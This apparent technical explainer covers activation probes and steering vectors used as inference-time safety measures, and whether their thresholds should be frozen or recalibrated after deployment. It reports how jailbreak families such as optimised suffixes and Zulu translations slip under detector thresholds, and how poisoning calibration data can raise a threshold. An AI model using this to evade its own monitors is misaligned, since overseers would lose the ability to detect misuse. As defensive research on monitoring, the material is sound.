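# Freezing or recalibrating inference-time safety interventions after deployment

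## What an activation intervention stores from its calibration data

A large language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for the token, called its activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the activations at the last layer to pick the next token, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

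An activation intervention is a safety measure that works on these vectors while the model runs. It reads them to raise an alarm, or changes them to alter the model's behavior. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes alarms of this kind that Google DeepMind has put into versions of Gemini that the public uses, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

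An activation intervention depends on numbers that its developers estimated from calibration data before launch, such as the score above which an alarm sounds. After launch, users bring a different mix of inputs, called the deployment distribution. The operator can keep the old numbers (freezing) or estimate them again from deployment data (recalibrating). The less damaging choice depends on what the number measures and why it no longer fits.

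### Probes, steering vectors and a running example

Activation interventions rely on the empirical finding that many concepts, such as sentiment, language and truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *From Weights to Activations* and claim only that the correspondence is approximate but stable enough for interventions to work in practice.

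A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Developers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. In use, the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold. Running a probe takes very little compute because the model has already computed the activations, whereas a second language model would have to process every conversation again.

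A steering vector is a direction that a system adds to or removes from a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find one for refusal, developers can run the model on refusals and on compliant answers, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model.

The running example is a public chat model in which a probe scores each prompt for harmfulness, and a high score switches on a steering vector that pushes the model towards refusing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a similar system. Their switch measures how well an activation lines up with a "condition vector" extracted from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of ordinary instructions. With the refusal vector always on, a small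 Qwen chat model declined to name two countries that use the euro, but it answered once the switch was added.

### The general form

One formula covers this example and most of its relatives:

h′ = h + g(h) · a · σ · v

Here h is the activation before the intervention and h′ is the activation after it. The direction v is the steering vector, scaled to length one. The scaling statistic σ measures how widely activations spread along v in the calibration data, and the strength a is how far the system moves the activation, in units of σ. The gate g(h) determines whether the intervention is applied. In the running example, it equals 1 when the probe's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

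Suppose σ is 0.8 and a is 5, so an open gate moves the activation 4 units along v. If activations in real traffic spread twice as widely, the system still moves them 4 units, but that is only 2.5 standard deviations instead of 5 and may be too weak to produce a refusal.

The gate comes from work like that of Lee and colleagues. The product a·σ·v comes from *Inference-Time Intervention*, in which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered models towards truthful answers without a gate. They learned the direction v, taking it either from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average true and average false activations. They measured σ as the standard deviation along that direction, using the same question-and-answer data. They chose the strength a by trying a range of values, and they offer no theory of the best one because it depends on how much helpfulness an operator will give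 up for truthfulness.

Thresholds are measured numbers too, but developers anchor them to different things:

- Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set theirs so that at most 1% of harmless calibration prompts reach it. With 1,000 such prompts it sits near the tenth-highest score.
- Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, set it at the fifth percentile of 100 harmful prompts, aiming to catch about 95% of them.
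- Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error on validation data, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

A shift in harmless traffic therefore miscalibrates the first threshold but does not change the second one's detection rate. To tell whether a threshold is still calibrated, an operator has to know which rate it was set to maintain.

Some interventions store far more than a threshold and a scale. Shire and Kim's probe standardises every number in the activation, so it stores a mean and a standard deviation for each. *GAPS* (2026) fits two normal distributions to each neuron's activations, one for the wanted concept and one for the unwanted concept, and steers a neuron only when its current value is more likely under the unwanted concept's distribution. Other systems store an activation cap, which limits how far an activation may lie along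 a direction.

### Three treatments after deployment

The plainest treatment is to freeze every number. The threshold and σ on the last day of service are those of the first.

A second approach freezes the rule but lets its output vary with each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on-off gate with a value between 0 and 1 for each token. A small classifier, trained to separate examples of unwanted behaviour from neutral ones, estimates how closely each token resembles the unwanted examples, and that estimate sets the fraction of the full steering that the token receives. The classifier's weights don't change after training, so if harmless users write in a style that the neutral examples lacked, the classifier can keep misclassifying their text throughout deployment.

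The third treatment re-estimates the numbers from deployment data, and how this is done matters as much as the calculation. In a reviewed release, staff collect a sample, check what it contains, compute new numbers, test them and ship them as a version they can withdraw. In automatic updating, the system computes the numbers itself, for instance by setting the threshold at the top 1% of the latest 1,000 scores, without anyone checking the inputs first. Image-model researchers have long used an automatic form, in which they recompute the statistics of a component called batch normalization on new images.

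### Four changes that can make old numbers wrong

Write π for the share of harmful prompts, p₀ for the distribution of scores among harmless prompts and p₁ for the distribution among harmful ones. The scores in live traffic then follow

p(s) = (1 − π) · p₀(s) + π · p₁(s)

Harmless variation in prompts changes p₀. When users switch to another language, paste in longer documents or start asking about a topic such as computer security, their harmless prompts score differently from those in the calibration data.

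When the share of harmful inputs changes, π changes, but a threshold's false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags) and true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs it flags) stay the same. If the share rises, there are more alarms, and more of them are correct. A threshold set to hold one of these rates doesn't need to be reset, though an operator who balanced the two kinds of error may now want a different balance.

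The behaviour the intervention guards against can also change. Attackers may phrase requests in new ways, which alters p₁, or the operator may redraw the line between harmful and acceptable, which moves some prompts from one group to the other.

Finally, the operator may change the model. The same prompt then produces a different activation, so p₀ and p₁ both move even if users behave as before. Shire and Kim found that one such update raised a frozen threshold's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. The effect depends heavily on the type of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often a frozen probe became markedly worse at tasks such as ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones. This happened in 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning.

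A model update is the easiest of the four to isolate. The operator knows its date and can run the old labeled calibration prompts through the new model, so any difference in their scores comes from the model. But in live traffic the operator sees only p(s) and has to guess which of π, p₀ and p₁ changed it.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the main kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while each input keeps its probability of being harmful. Under prior probability shift, or label shift, the share of each class changes while the inputs within a class look as before. Under concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their labels change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlabelled inputs are not enough to tell which shift has occurred.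 Its demonstration uses two overlapping bell curves, and it also works for the running example with some made-up numbers.

Suppose harmless calibration prompts score around 0 and harmful ones around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of prompts are harmful. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. After launch, the group of scores around 3 grows from 1% of traffic to 10%. One explanation is label shift, in which attackers have arrived, a tenth of all prompts are harmful, and the threshold still flags only 1% of the harmless ones. The other is covariate shift, in which users have taken up topics that score high, but a prompt with a given score is as likely to be harmful as it was before. In the calibration data, a prompt that scored 3 was about as likely to be harmless as harmful, because harmless prompts were so much more common. Under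 covariate shift, therefore, only about 5% of traffic is harmful, and the threshold flags roughly 3.5% of harmless prompts instead of the intended 1%. Both explanations predict the same distribution of scores, so collecting more scores will not help the operator choose between them.

Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a world in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same. An operator who tightens the usage policy creates a mild version of this, because the same request can now count as a violation.

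A better probe could remove some of the ambiguity, because the more cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate, the less room there is for rival explanations. But Schwarz argues that whether a request is harmful depends on the text, the person's intent and context such as authorisation. A probe has no independent access to the last two. A request to analyse a piece of malware, for example, can come from an incident-response team or from someone who means to deploy it. In Schwarz's 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic, the scores overlapped so much that frozen thresholds wrongly blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. A trained probe also doesn't replace labels. For scores that estimate whether a model's answer is correct, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) proves that populations with different true accuracy at the same score can look identical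 to anyone with only unlabelled inputs and a fixed probe.

If only π has changed, an operator can estimate the new share from unlabelled scores. Evidence for that assumption has to come from a source other than the scores, such as a reviewed sample of conversations.

### What the errors cost

A well-meant update can make an intervention miss more harmful prompts. In the made-up traffic above, suppose the attackers are real and an automatic system holds the overall share of flagged prompts at its original 1.7%. It raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.94, and detection falls from 75% to 17%, because the system adjusts for the attack as if it were harmless drift. Shire and Kim measured the same effect with real probes. They carried a threshold across a model update by keeping its rank among unlabelled prompts, and let the harmful share rise from 1% to 5` at the same time. On one dataset,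 probes that caught 37% to 42% of harmful prompts before the update caught 21% to 23% afterward.

When the drift is harmless, a frozen intervention is triggered by more harmless prompts. In the other version of the made-up traffic, 35,000 of every million harmless prompts trigger it instead of 10,000, and in the running example each of those users gets a refusal. These users are unlikely to be a random sample, because most of the errors affect people who differ most from the calibration data, by language or by profession.

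Steering can make a model's answers worse as well as make it refuse. Lee and colleagues note that a strong push can make text incoherent and a weak one may do nothing, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that uniform steering lowers performance on inputs that don't need it. A stored σ that is too large for current traffic damages answers every time the gate opens, even if the threshold is perfect.

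Recalibration also lets anyone who can add inputs to the calibration data change the stored values. A threshold at the top 1% of 1,000 reference prompts is set by about ten of them, so an attacker who adds ten very high-scoring prompts can raise it above the score of every harmless prompt in the set. Freezing the values prevents this attack but gives attackers a fixed target to practise against, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

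## Detection thresholds on real user traffic

A common way to set a threshold is the one Shire and Kim used, which needs only harmless prompts. For a permitted false-positive rate α, the threshold τ is the score that a share α of the harmless calibration prompts exceed:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in the harmless calibration set }

where s(x) is the score of prompt x. Harmful prompts play no part in the calculation, so the detection rate is whatever share of attacks happens to score above τ.

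The quantile works for score distributions of any shape, but the false-positive rate stays near α only while a new harmless prompt is as likely as a calibration prompt to score above τ. If real users' harmless prompts score higher than the calibration prompts, the system flags too many of them. If they score lower, the false-positive rate falls below α, and the operator could have lowered the threshold to catch more attacks without exceeding α.

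### What recalibration gains and loses

In the same made-up bell curves as before, harmless prompts score around 0, attacks score around 3, and a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of attacks. If users start pasting in longer documents after launch and the harmless scores rise by 0.5, the frozen threshold flags 3.4% of harmless prompts. Recalibrating the threshold to 2.83 restores the 1% rate, but the attack scores haven't changed, so the system now catches only 57% of attacks.

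In a week with a million harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks, recalibrating would prevent about 24,000 false alarms and let through about 180 more attacks. That may be worth it if every alarm ends in a refusal. It is harder to justify if an alarm only sends the conversation to a second, more thorough classifier, because false alarms then do little more than use extra computing time.

Attack scores can shift too. For example, a new system prompt might move every activation along the probe's direction and raise all scores by 0.5. The frozen threshold then catches 88% of attacks, and recalibrating lowers this to 75%. In this case, the operator loses only the extra detection that came with the unplanned false alarms, and both error rates return to their launch values.

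| Traffic | Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in calibration | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Harmless scores up 0.5, frozen | 2.33 | 3.4% | 75% |
| Harmless scores up 0.5, recalibrated | 2.83 | 1% | 57% |
| All scores up 0.5, frozen | 2.33 | 3.4% | 88% |
| All scores up 0.5, recalibrated | 2.83 | 1% | 75% |

An operator who samples only harmless traffic cannot tell the two shifts apart. The harmless scores are identical in both, so the new threshold is 2.83 in both, but detection at that threshold could be 57% or 75%. To find out which, the operator needs labelled attacks that resemble the current ones.

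### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how thresholds behave when they move from tidy calibration data to prompts that people actually typed. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with a bank of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.
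- GradSafe compares gradients, the weight changes that training on a prompt would call for, with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations of a range of layers.
- A linear probe, trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts, scores the activations at one layer.

A fifth detector, the baseline, reads only the text and flags prompts with improbable sequences of words. The team ran all five detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of attack. Some families add an optimised string of characters to the request, one translates the request into Zulu, and others have a second language model rewrite it until the attack succeeds.

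They first set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On Llama 2, where they checked this, MTK stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%, and GradSafe 7.8% to 30.4%. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

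The team then recalibrated on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured detection again. The table gives the results for the two Llama models, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | Llama 2: ToxicChat prompts flagged at the Dolly threshold | Llama 2: attacks caught before → after recalibration | Llama 3: ToxicChat prompts flagged at the Dolly threshold | Llama 3: attacks caught before → after recalibration |
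|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% → 57.0% | 11.6% | 93.3% → 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% → 70.5% | 12.4% | 88.0% → 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% → 69.7% | 11.0% | 85.6% → 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% → 48.8% | 6.8% | 13.1% → 8.5% |
| Text baseline | 16.2% | 34.3% → 25.2% | 12.2% | 28.6% → 23.3% |

On curated prompts, MTK on Llama 2 detected about 96% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. On real user traffic, keeping the same threshold maintains 96% detection but flags almost a quarter of harmless prompts, while recalibrating to 5% false positives lowers detection to 57%. Recalibration caused proportionally larger losses on the other two models, cutting the linear probe's detection from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna and GradSafe's from 75.4% to 35.0% on Mistral.

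Recalibration can also lower a threshold. HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts at the Dolly threshold. Lowering the threshold to flag the full 5% raised its detection rate, but only from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Chance does not explain the overruns. A threshold set on only 200 calibration prompts can miss its target, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone should rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the combinations exceeded that. When they recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the overrun shrank. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak markers changed little, so a few attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts were not the cause either.

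MTK and the linear probe overran partly because Dolly was used both to build them and to calibrate their thresholds. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts for the two detectors, so new Dolly prompts looked unusually harmless to both, and the thresholds came out too low. This overlap doesn't fully explain the overruns, because the text baseline has no reference prompts and also overran on all four models. The overlap is easy to avoid by taking calibration prompts from a dataset that wasn't used to train the detector.

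Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, although neither kind of transfer was exact. An operator without its own logs could therefore do better by calibrating on someone else's real traffic than on curated instructions. Unlike curated prompts, however, real logs may contain attacks, which raise the threshold if they are included in the calibration pool.

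A stricter threshold set on unrepresentative data is a poor substitute for calibrating on real traffic. *CyberCane* (2026) reports a similar problem with phishing filters that read only the text of emails. Three trained filters, calibrated to 1% false positives on older email collections, flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a 2025 collection. With a threshold so high that no legitimate validation message crossed it, the best filter still flagged 8.9% of the legitimate 2025 messages.

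### Attacks that rank high and still get through

Papers on detectors usually summarise performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the true-positive rate at each false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information and 1 for a perfect one.

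The AUROC covers all thresholds at once, so it does not change when every score rises by the same amount. It also gives false-positive rates of 40% or 60%, which no operator would accept, as much weight as those near 1%. In the bell-curve example, raising only the harmless scores by 0.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.96, while detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 57%.

The gap was much wider in the jailbreak study. One attack family, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. On Llama 3, MTK separated SAA prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.918, but at the recalibrated 5% threshold it caught only 0.2% of the SAA prompts. If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would give a detection rate of about 63%.

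A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss a whole attack family, because attack prompts built from one template get similar scores. If all of them score higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5%, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate detects none of them. On Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that SAA scores clustered just under the threshold. Detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of eleven of the 500 harmless test prompts. Routine recalibration on a slightly different sample could therefore switch detection of that whole family on or off, while the average detection rate over twelve families would barely change.

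Attack families other than SAA also combined a high AUROC with low detection. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and detection below 20%. Excluding SAA, 9 pairings still did, mostly because of the Zulu translations. MTK on Mistral caught every SAA prompt but missed about nine in ten prompts from the AutoDAN and DrAttack families.

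The original SAA prompts all shared one underlying request, so the team built 850 new ones from different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. With the suffix removed, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests. Adding the suffix was therefore enough to lower most of their scores below the threshold.

At a 1% false-positive rate, which is closer to what a public service could tolerate, the best average detection by any internal detector was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK had a higher average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%, so an operator choosing between the two by AUROC would have picked the worse detector for this false-positive rate. The text baseline was weak overall but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% setting, because the suffixes look like gibberish. Adding a second detector that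 takes little compute and misses different attacks may therefore catch more attacks than any adjustment to the first one's threshold.

The attackers in the study submitted published prompts without trying to evade these particular detectors, so a determined attacker would probably get past them more often. However, the detection rates count attack prompts, not harm, and many of the missed prompts may have achieved little. When the team checked 40 model answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

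### Changing the examples behind the score

An operator who learns that a detector misses a family of attacks can move the threshold or add examples of those attacks to the detector's reference data. Adding examples requires retraining a probe or, for MTK, swapping prompts in the reference bank. Either method changes the detector's scores, including those of harmless prompts, so the operator also needs to recalibrate the threshold.

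Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, recalibrated to 5%, and measured detection of SAA and the other eleven attack families.

| Model | SAA caught, before → after | Other eleven families caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
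| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

In a control that used ordinary malicious prompts instead of SAA examples, SAA detection on Llama 3 and Vicuna stayed near zero. The improvement on those models therefore came from the SAA examples, though detection elsewhere fell by a few points. On Mistral, adding SAA examples lowered detection of SAA itself and removed most of the protection against other attacks. MTK flags prompts whose position among the reference prompts is unusual, not prompts that lie close to malicious ones, so adding malicious examples does not necessarily raise the scores of similar attacks.

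Even a random redraw of the bank had large effects. With the test prompts held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were drawn. On every model, the configuration that MTK's developers released ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 draws, so an operator who rebuilds the bank will probably get somewhat worse results than the released version gives. Small defects in the data also mattered. On Llama 2, MTK ranked SAA better when more malformed entries from one source dataset landed in the malicious half of the bank (rank correlation 0.83), so cleaning the data would have made the detector look worse on that family.

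### Thresholds that switch on steering

When a threshold opens a steering gate, as in the running example, a misplaced one changes answers as well as alarm counts.

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, built a gate of this kind to stop models from reciting their training data word for word. A probe scores the activation at each token, and the system steers only where the score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores on text from the Pile, a large training corpus, so the gate should open at 10% of tokens. On other Pile text it opened at 10.1%. With the threshold frozen, the rate on other kinds of text was:

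- 12.7% on chat instructions
- 11.3% on long passages
- 10.7% on text full of names
- 5.7% on grade-school maths problems
- 3.8% on answers full of numbers

Nobody had labelled which tokens the model was reciting, so these are not false-positive rates. A low rate on number-heavy answers could mean that they contain less memorized text, or that the threshold is too high for them. A threshold that is too high would matter for privacy, because operators especially don't want a model to recite phone and account numbers. Recalibrating to 10% on each type of text would even out the rates but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

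In this version of the gate, the correction also grows as the score rises further above the threshold, so a threshold that is too low makes the system steer more tokens and steer each of them harder. In one experiment, Zhang, Shang and Li fine-tuned a Qwen model on medical abstracts until it recited 91% of them. Recitation fell to 23% when the gate was set to open at 5% of tokens, and to 5% when it was set to open at 10%. But on documents that the model should have handled normally, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 1.1 without steering to 2.0 at the 5% setting and 4.4 at the 10% setting. When outcomes depend this strongly on how often the gate opens, a drift from 10% to 12.7% on chat text matters.

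The threshold's position can also matter very little. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steer a reasoning model only once, at the third token of its written reasoning, if a linear gate classifies the request as harmful. They chose the gate's threshold to catch as many harmful requests as possible while triggering on at most 5% (four) of 90 harmless development prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of fully safe responses to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 29% to 82%.

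As the permitted false-positive rate varied from 1% to 10%, the gate opened on 0.7% to 5.9% of 500 ordinary instructions, but the share of safe responses to the harmful requests stayed at 82%. Nearly all of those requests must have scored well above every threshold in the range. With scores so far apart, an operator can choose the strictest threshold with almost no loss of safety, and moderate drift does little damage. Disguised requests like those in the jailbreak study may score much closer to the threshold.

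In the same experiments, removing the gate made the system steer every response and doubled refusals of harmless instructions from 5.3% to 10.7%. With the gate in place, the rate was 5.4%. A threshold that drifts too low can therefore at worst double these refusals for ordinary users, while one that drifts too high removes the protection.

*REACT* recommends recalibrating the gate on harmless traffic from the domain where it will run, and monitoring it there, because a different language, dialect or user population can change how often the gate opens. This advice fits the ToxicChat results, but the *REACT* experiments do not test it. The 500 harmless instructions were short, general and in English, and the evaluation included no real deployment traffic.

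### When no threshold will do

Recalibration changes the threshold but not the scores, so it can correct for a shift in scores only if harmful and harmless prompts still score differently. If their scores have become similar, any threshold that catches most harmful prompts will also flag many harmless ones, and the probe needs a different score. Long prompts can shift the scores or make them similar, depending on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens.

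Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, in which a short request sits among whole code repositories. On these long prompts, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless traffic, so it was barely more likely to flag an attack than a harmless prompt.

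This happens because the scores are averaged over all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens and raises the score of each of those 200 by 10 units, the average rises by about 0.002. A single pair of error rates does not prove that every threshold fails, but a usable threshold would have to detect that 0.002 difference between prompts that contain entirely different code, and recalibration is very unlikely to find one.

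Probes that take the highest token score instead of the average failed in the opposite way. One of them missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The more tokens a prompt has, the more likely it is that at least one scores high. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. Then a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. If token scores follow a bell curve, raising the threshold from about 4.8 to 6.0 standard deviations would bring the long prompts back to 0.1%. Recalibration might therefore work for these probes, most naturally with separate thresholds for short and long prompts, but it would take testing to find out whether the attacks still score above the higher threshold.

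The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, whose records of a single task can be very long. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that scores every token and raises an alert at the first one above the threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The probe could flag more than 5% of users' harmless tasks if they run longer than those in the validation set. But the validation records were deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday work could instead be lower.

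Kramár and colleagues solved most of the long-prompt problem by changing how the probe's score is calculated. A probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it had trained only on short ones. For a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

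Retraining does not always need much data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognise situations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They tested the probes on real material such as medical notes and requests for harmful help, and the average AUROC was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data to the training set raised the average to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter language model prompted for the same task.

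Changing the threshold could not have produced that gain, because it does not affect the AUROC. But the gain does not show how well the retrained probes perform at a strict threshold. Before retraining, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. The jailbreak results suggest that the detection rate after retraining cannot be reliably inferred from the AUROC.

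An operator needs labelled examples of both kinds from current traffic to find out which remedy applies. It can then plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold and see whether any threshold is acceptable. If one is, moving to that threshold is enough.

Harmless examples are easy to collect, but harmful ones may be scarce. Half of the 32 examples in the high-stakes experiment were positive. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, an operator would have to review about 16,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 16 attacks. Reviewing only the prompts that already score high takes much less work, but it leaves out the attacks that the probe scores low, which the operator most needs to find.

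## Steering strength on new inputs and new models

When a gate opens, the system moves the activation a·σ units along the steering vector, so a wrong σ changes how strongly it steers every answer that opens the gate. A misplaced threshold changes which answers those are.

### From a chosen strength to a push

With σ, developers can use one strength in many places. Li and colleagues steer the outputs of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the activation. They train a probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones, then steer only the heads whose probes are most accurate. Each of these heads has its own σ, so a strength of 10 shifts each head's output by ten standard deviations, although the distance in activation units differs from head to head.

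On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, this method raised the truthfulness of the Alpaca model from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain was smaller on three benchmarks with different data. Even on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues measured σ at the last token of complete question-and-answer pairs but applied the push at every token of a new answer, so σ came from a somewhat different population than the tokens being steered.

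Other methods replace σ with the activation's norm, which is its length as a vector. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) defines relative strength as the length of the push divided by the average norm of unsteered activations at the same layer. If the norm averages 50, a push of length 4 has a relative strength of 8%. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the median norm instead, which differs from the mean by about 1% at the layers it steers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each push by the norm of the activation it changes, so there is no stored average to go out of date.

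### When the spread doubles

In the running example, σ is 0.8 and a is 5, so the system pushes activations 4 units towards refusal. Suppose activations for harmful prompts are centred around 0 along that direction before the push, and the model refuses whenever the pushed activation exceeds 3. The model then refuses 89% of harmful prompts.

If the spread, σ, doubles to 1.6, a frozen system still pushes by 4 units, while one that re-estimates σ pushes by 8. Which of them keeps the refusal rate constant depends on whether the refusal point has also moved. The table gives the push and the share of harmful prompts refused for both systems, and for one that sets its push at 8% of an average norm of 50.

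| Change after calibration | Frozen push | Re-estimated σ | Re-estimated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 units, 89% | 4 units, 89% | 4 units, 89% |
| Spread along v doubles, refusal point stays at 3 | 4 units, 73% | 8 units, 99.9% | 4 units, 73% |
| All activations double, refusal point moves to 6 | 4 units, 11% | 8 units, 89% | 8 units, 89% |

The norm barely changes in the second row because v is one of 4,096 directions. Doubling the spread along v raises the average norm from 50 to about 50.02. Two operators who recalibrate on the same traffic can therefore get pushes that differ by a factor of two if one stores a norm and the other stores a standard deviation.

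In the second row, keeping the refusal rate at 89% would take a push of 5 units, which none of the rules gives. Re-estimating σ pushes every steered activation twice as far as before, which produces more refusals than intended and raises the risk of incoherent text.

The third row describes a new model better than it describes new users. Most current models rescale an activation to a standard size before each layer uses it, so if all activations double, the push has to double to have the same effect. If only the users change, the weights that turn an activation into a refusal stay the same, so the second row is the more natural guess. But a long conversation or another language can change how later layers respond to the same push.

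Comparing σ with the norm helps to tell these two cases apart, but an operator can find the refusal point only by steering a sample of harmful prompts at several strengths and counting the refusals. An activation cap, which researchers have used on a direction called the Assistant Axis, avoids part of the problem because it limits where an activation ends up instead of how far it moves.

### Prompts that steering moves the wrong way

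The example assumes that a push along v always brings the model closer to refusing. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption prompt by prompt in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with the difference between two average activations. Their 40 datasets were mostly questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They steered a Llama 2 and a Qwen chat model at several strengths and measured, for each question, how much the score for the answer showing the behaviour rose or fell as the strength increased.

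In several datasets, steering lowered the score of the target answer for almost half of the questions. Irrelevant features explained part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labeled A and others when it was labeled B, even though the data that produced the vectors had balanced labels.

They also built vectors under a plain prompt and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the plain prompt tended to work under the others, but the effect was weaker on average, particularly on Qwen. Steering carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That is a drawback for safety, because operators most need steering where the unsteered model doesn't behave as they want.

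In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations. Across 36 datasets on the same Llama 2 model, steering shifted about a third of samples the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

Two measurements on labelled examples predicted which datasets would steer well:

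- Directional agreement: for each question, the researchers subtracted the activation on the answer without the behaviour from the activation on the answer with it. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions.
- Separability: they placed the activations on the line between the two group averages. Steering worked better when the two groups overlapped little.

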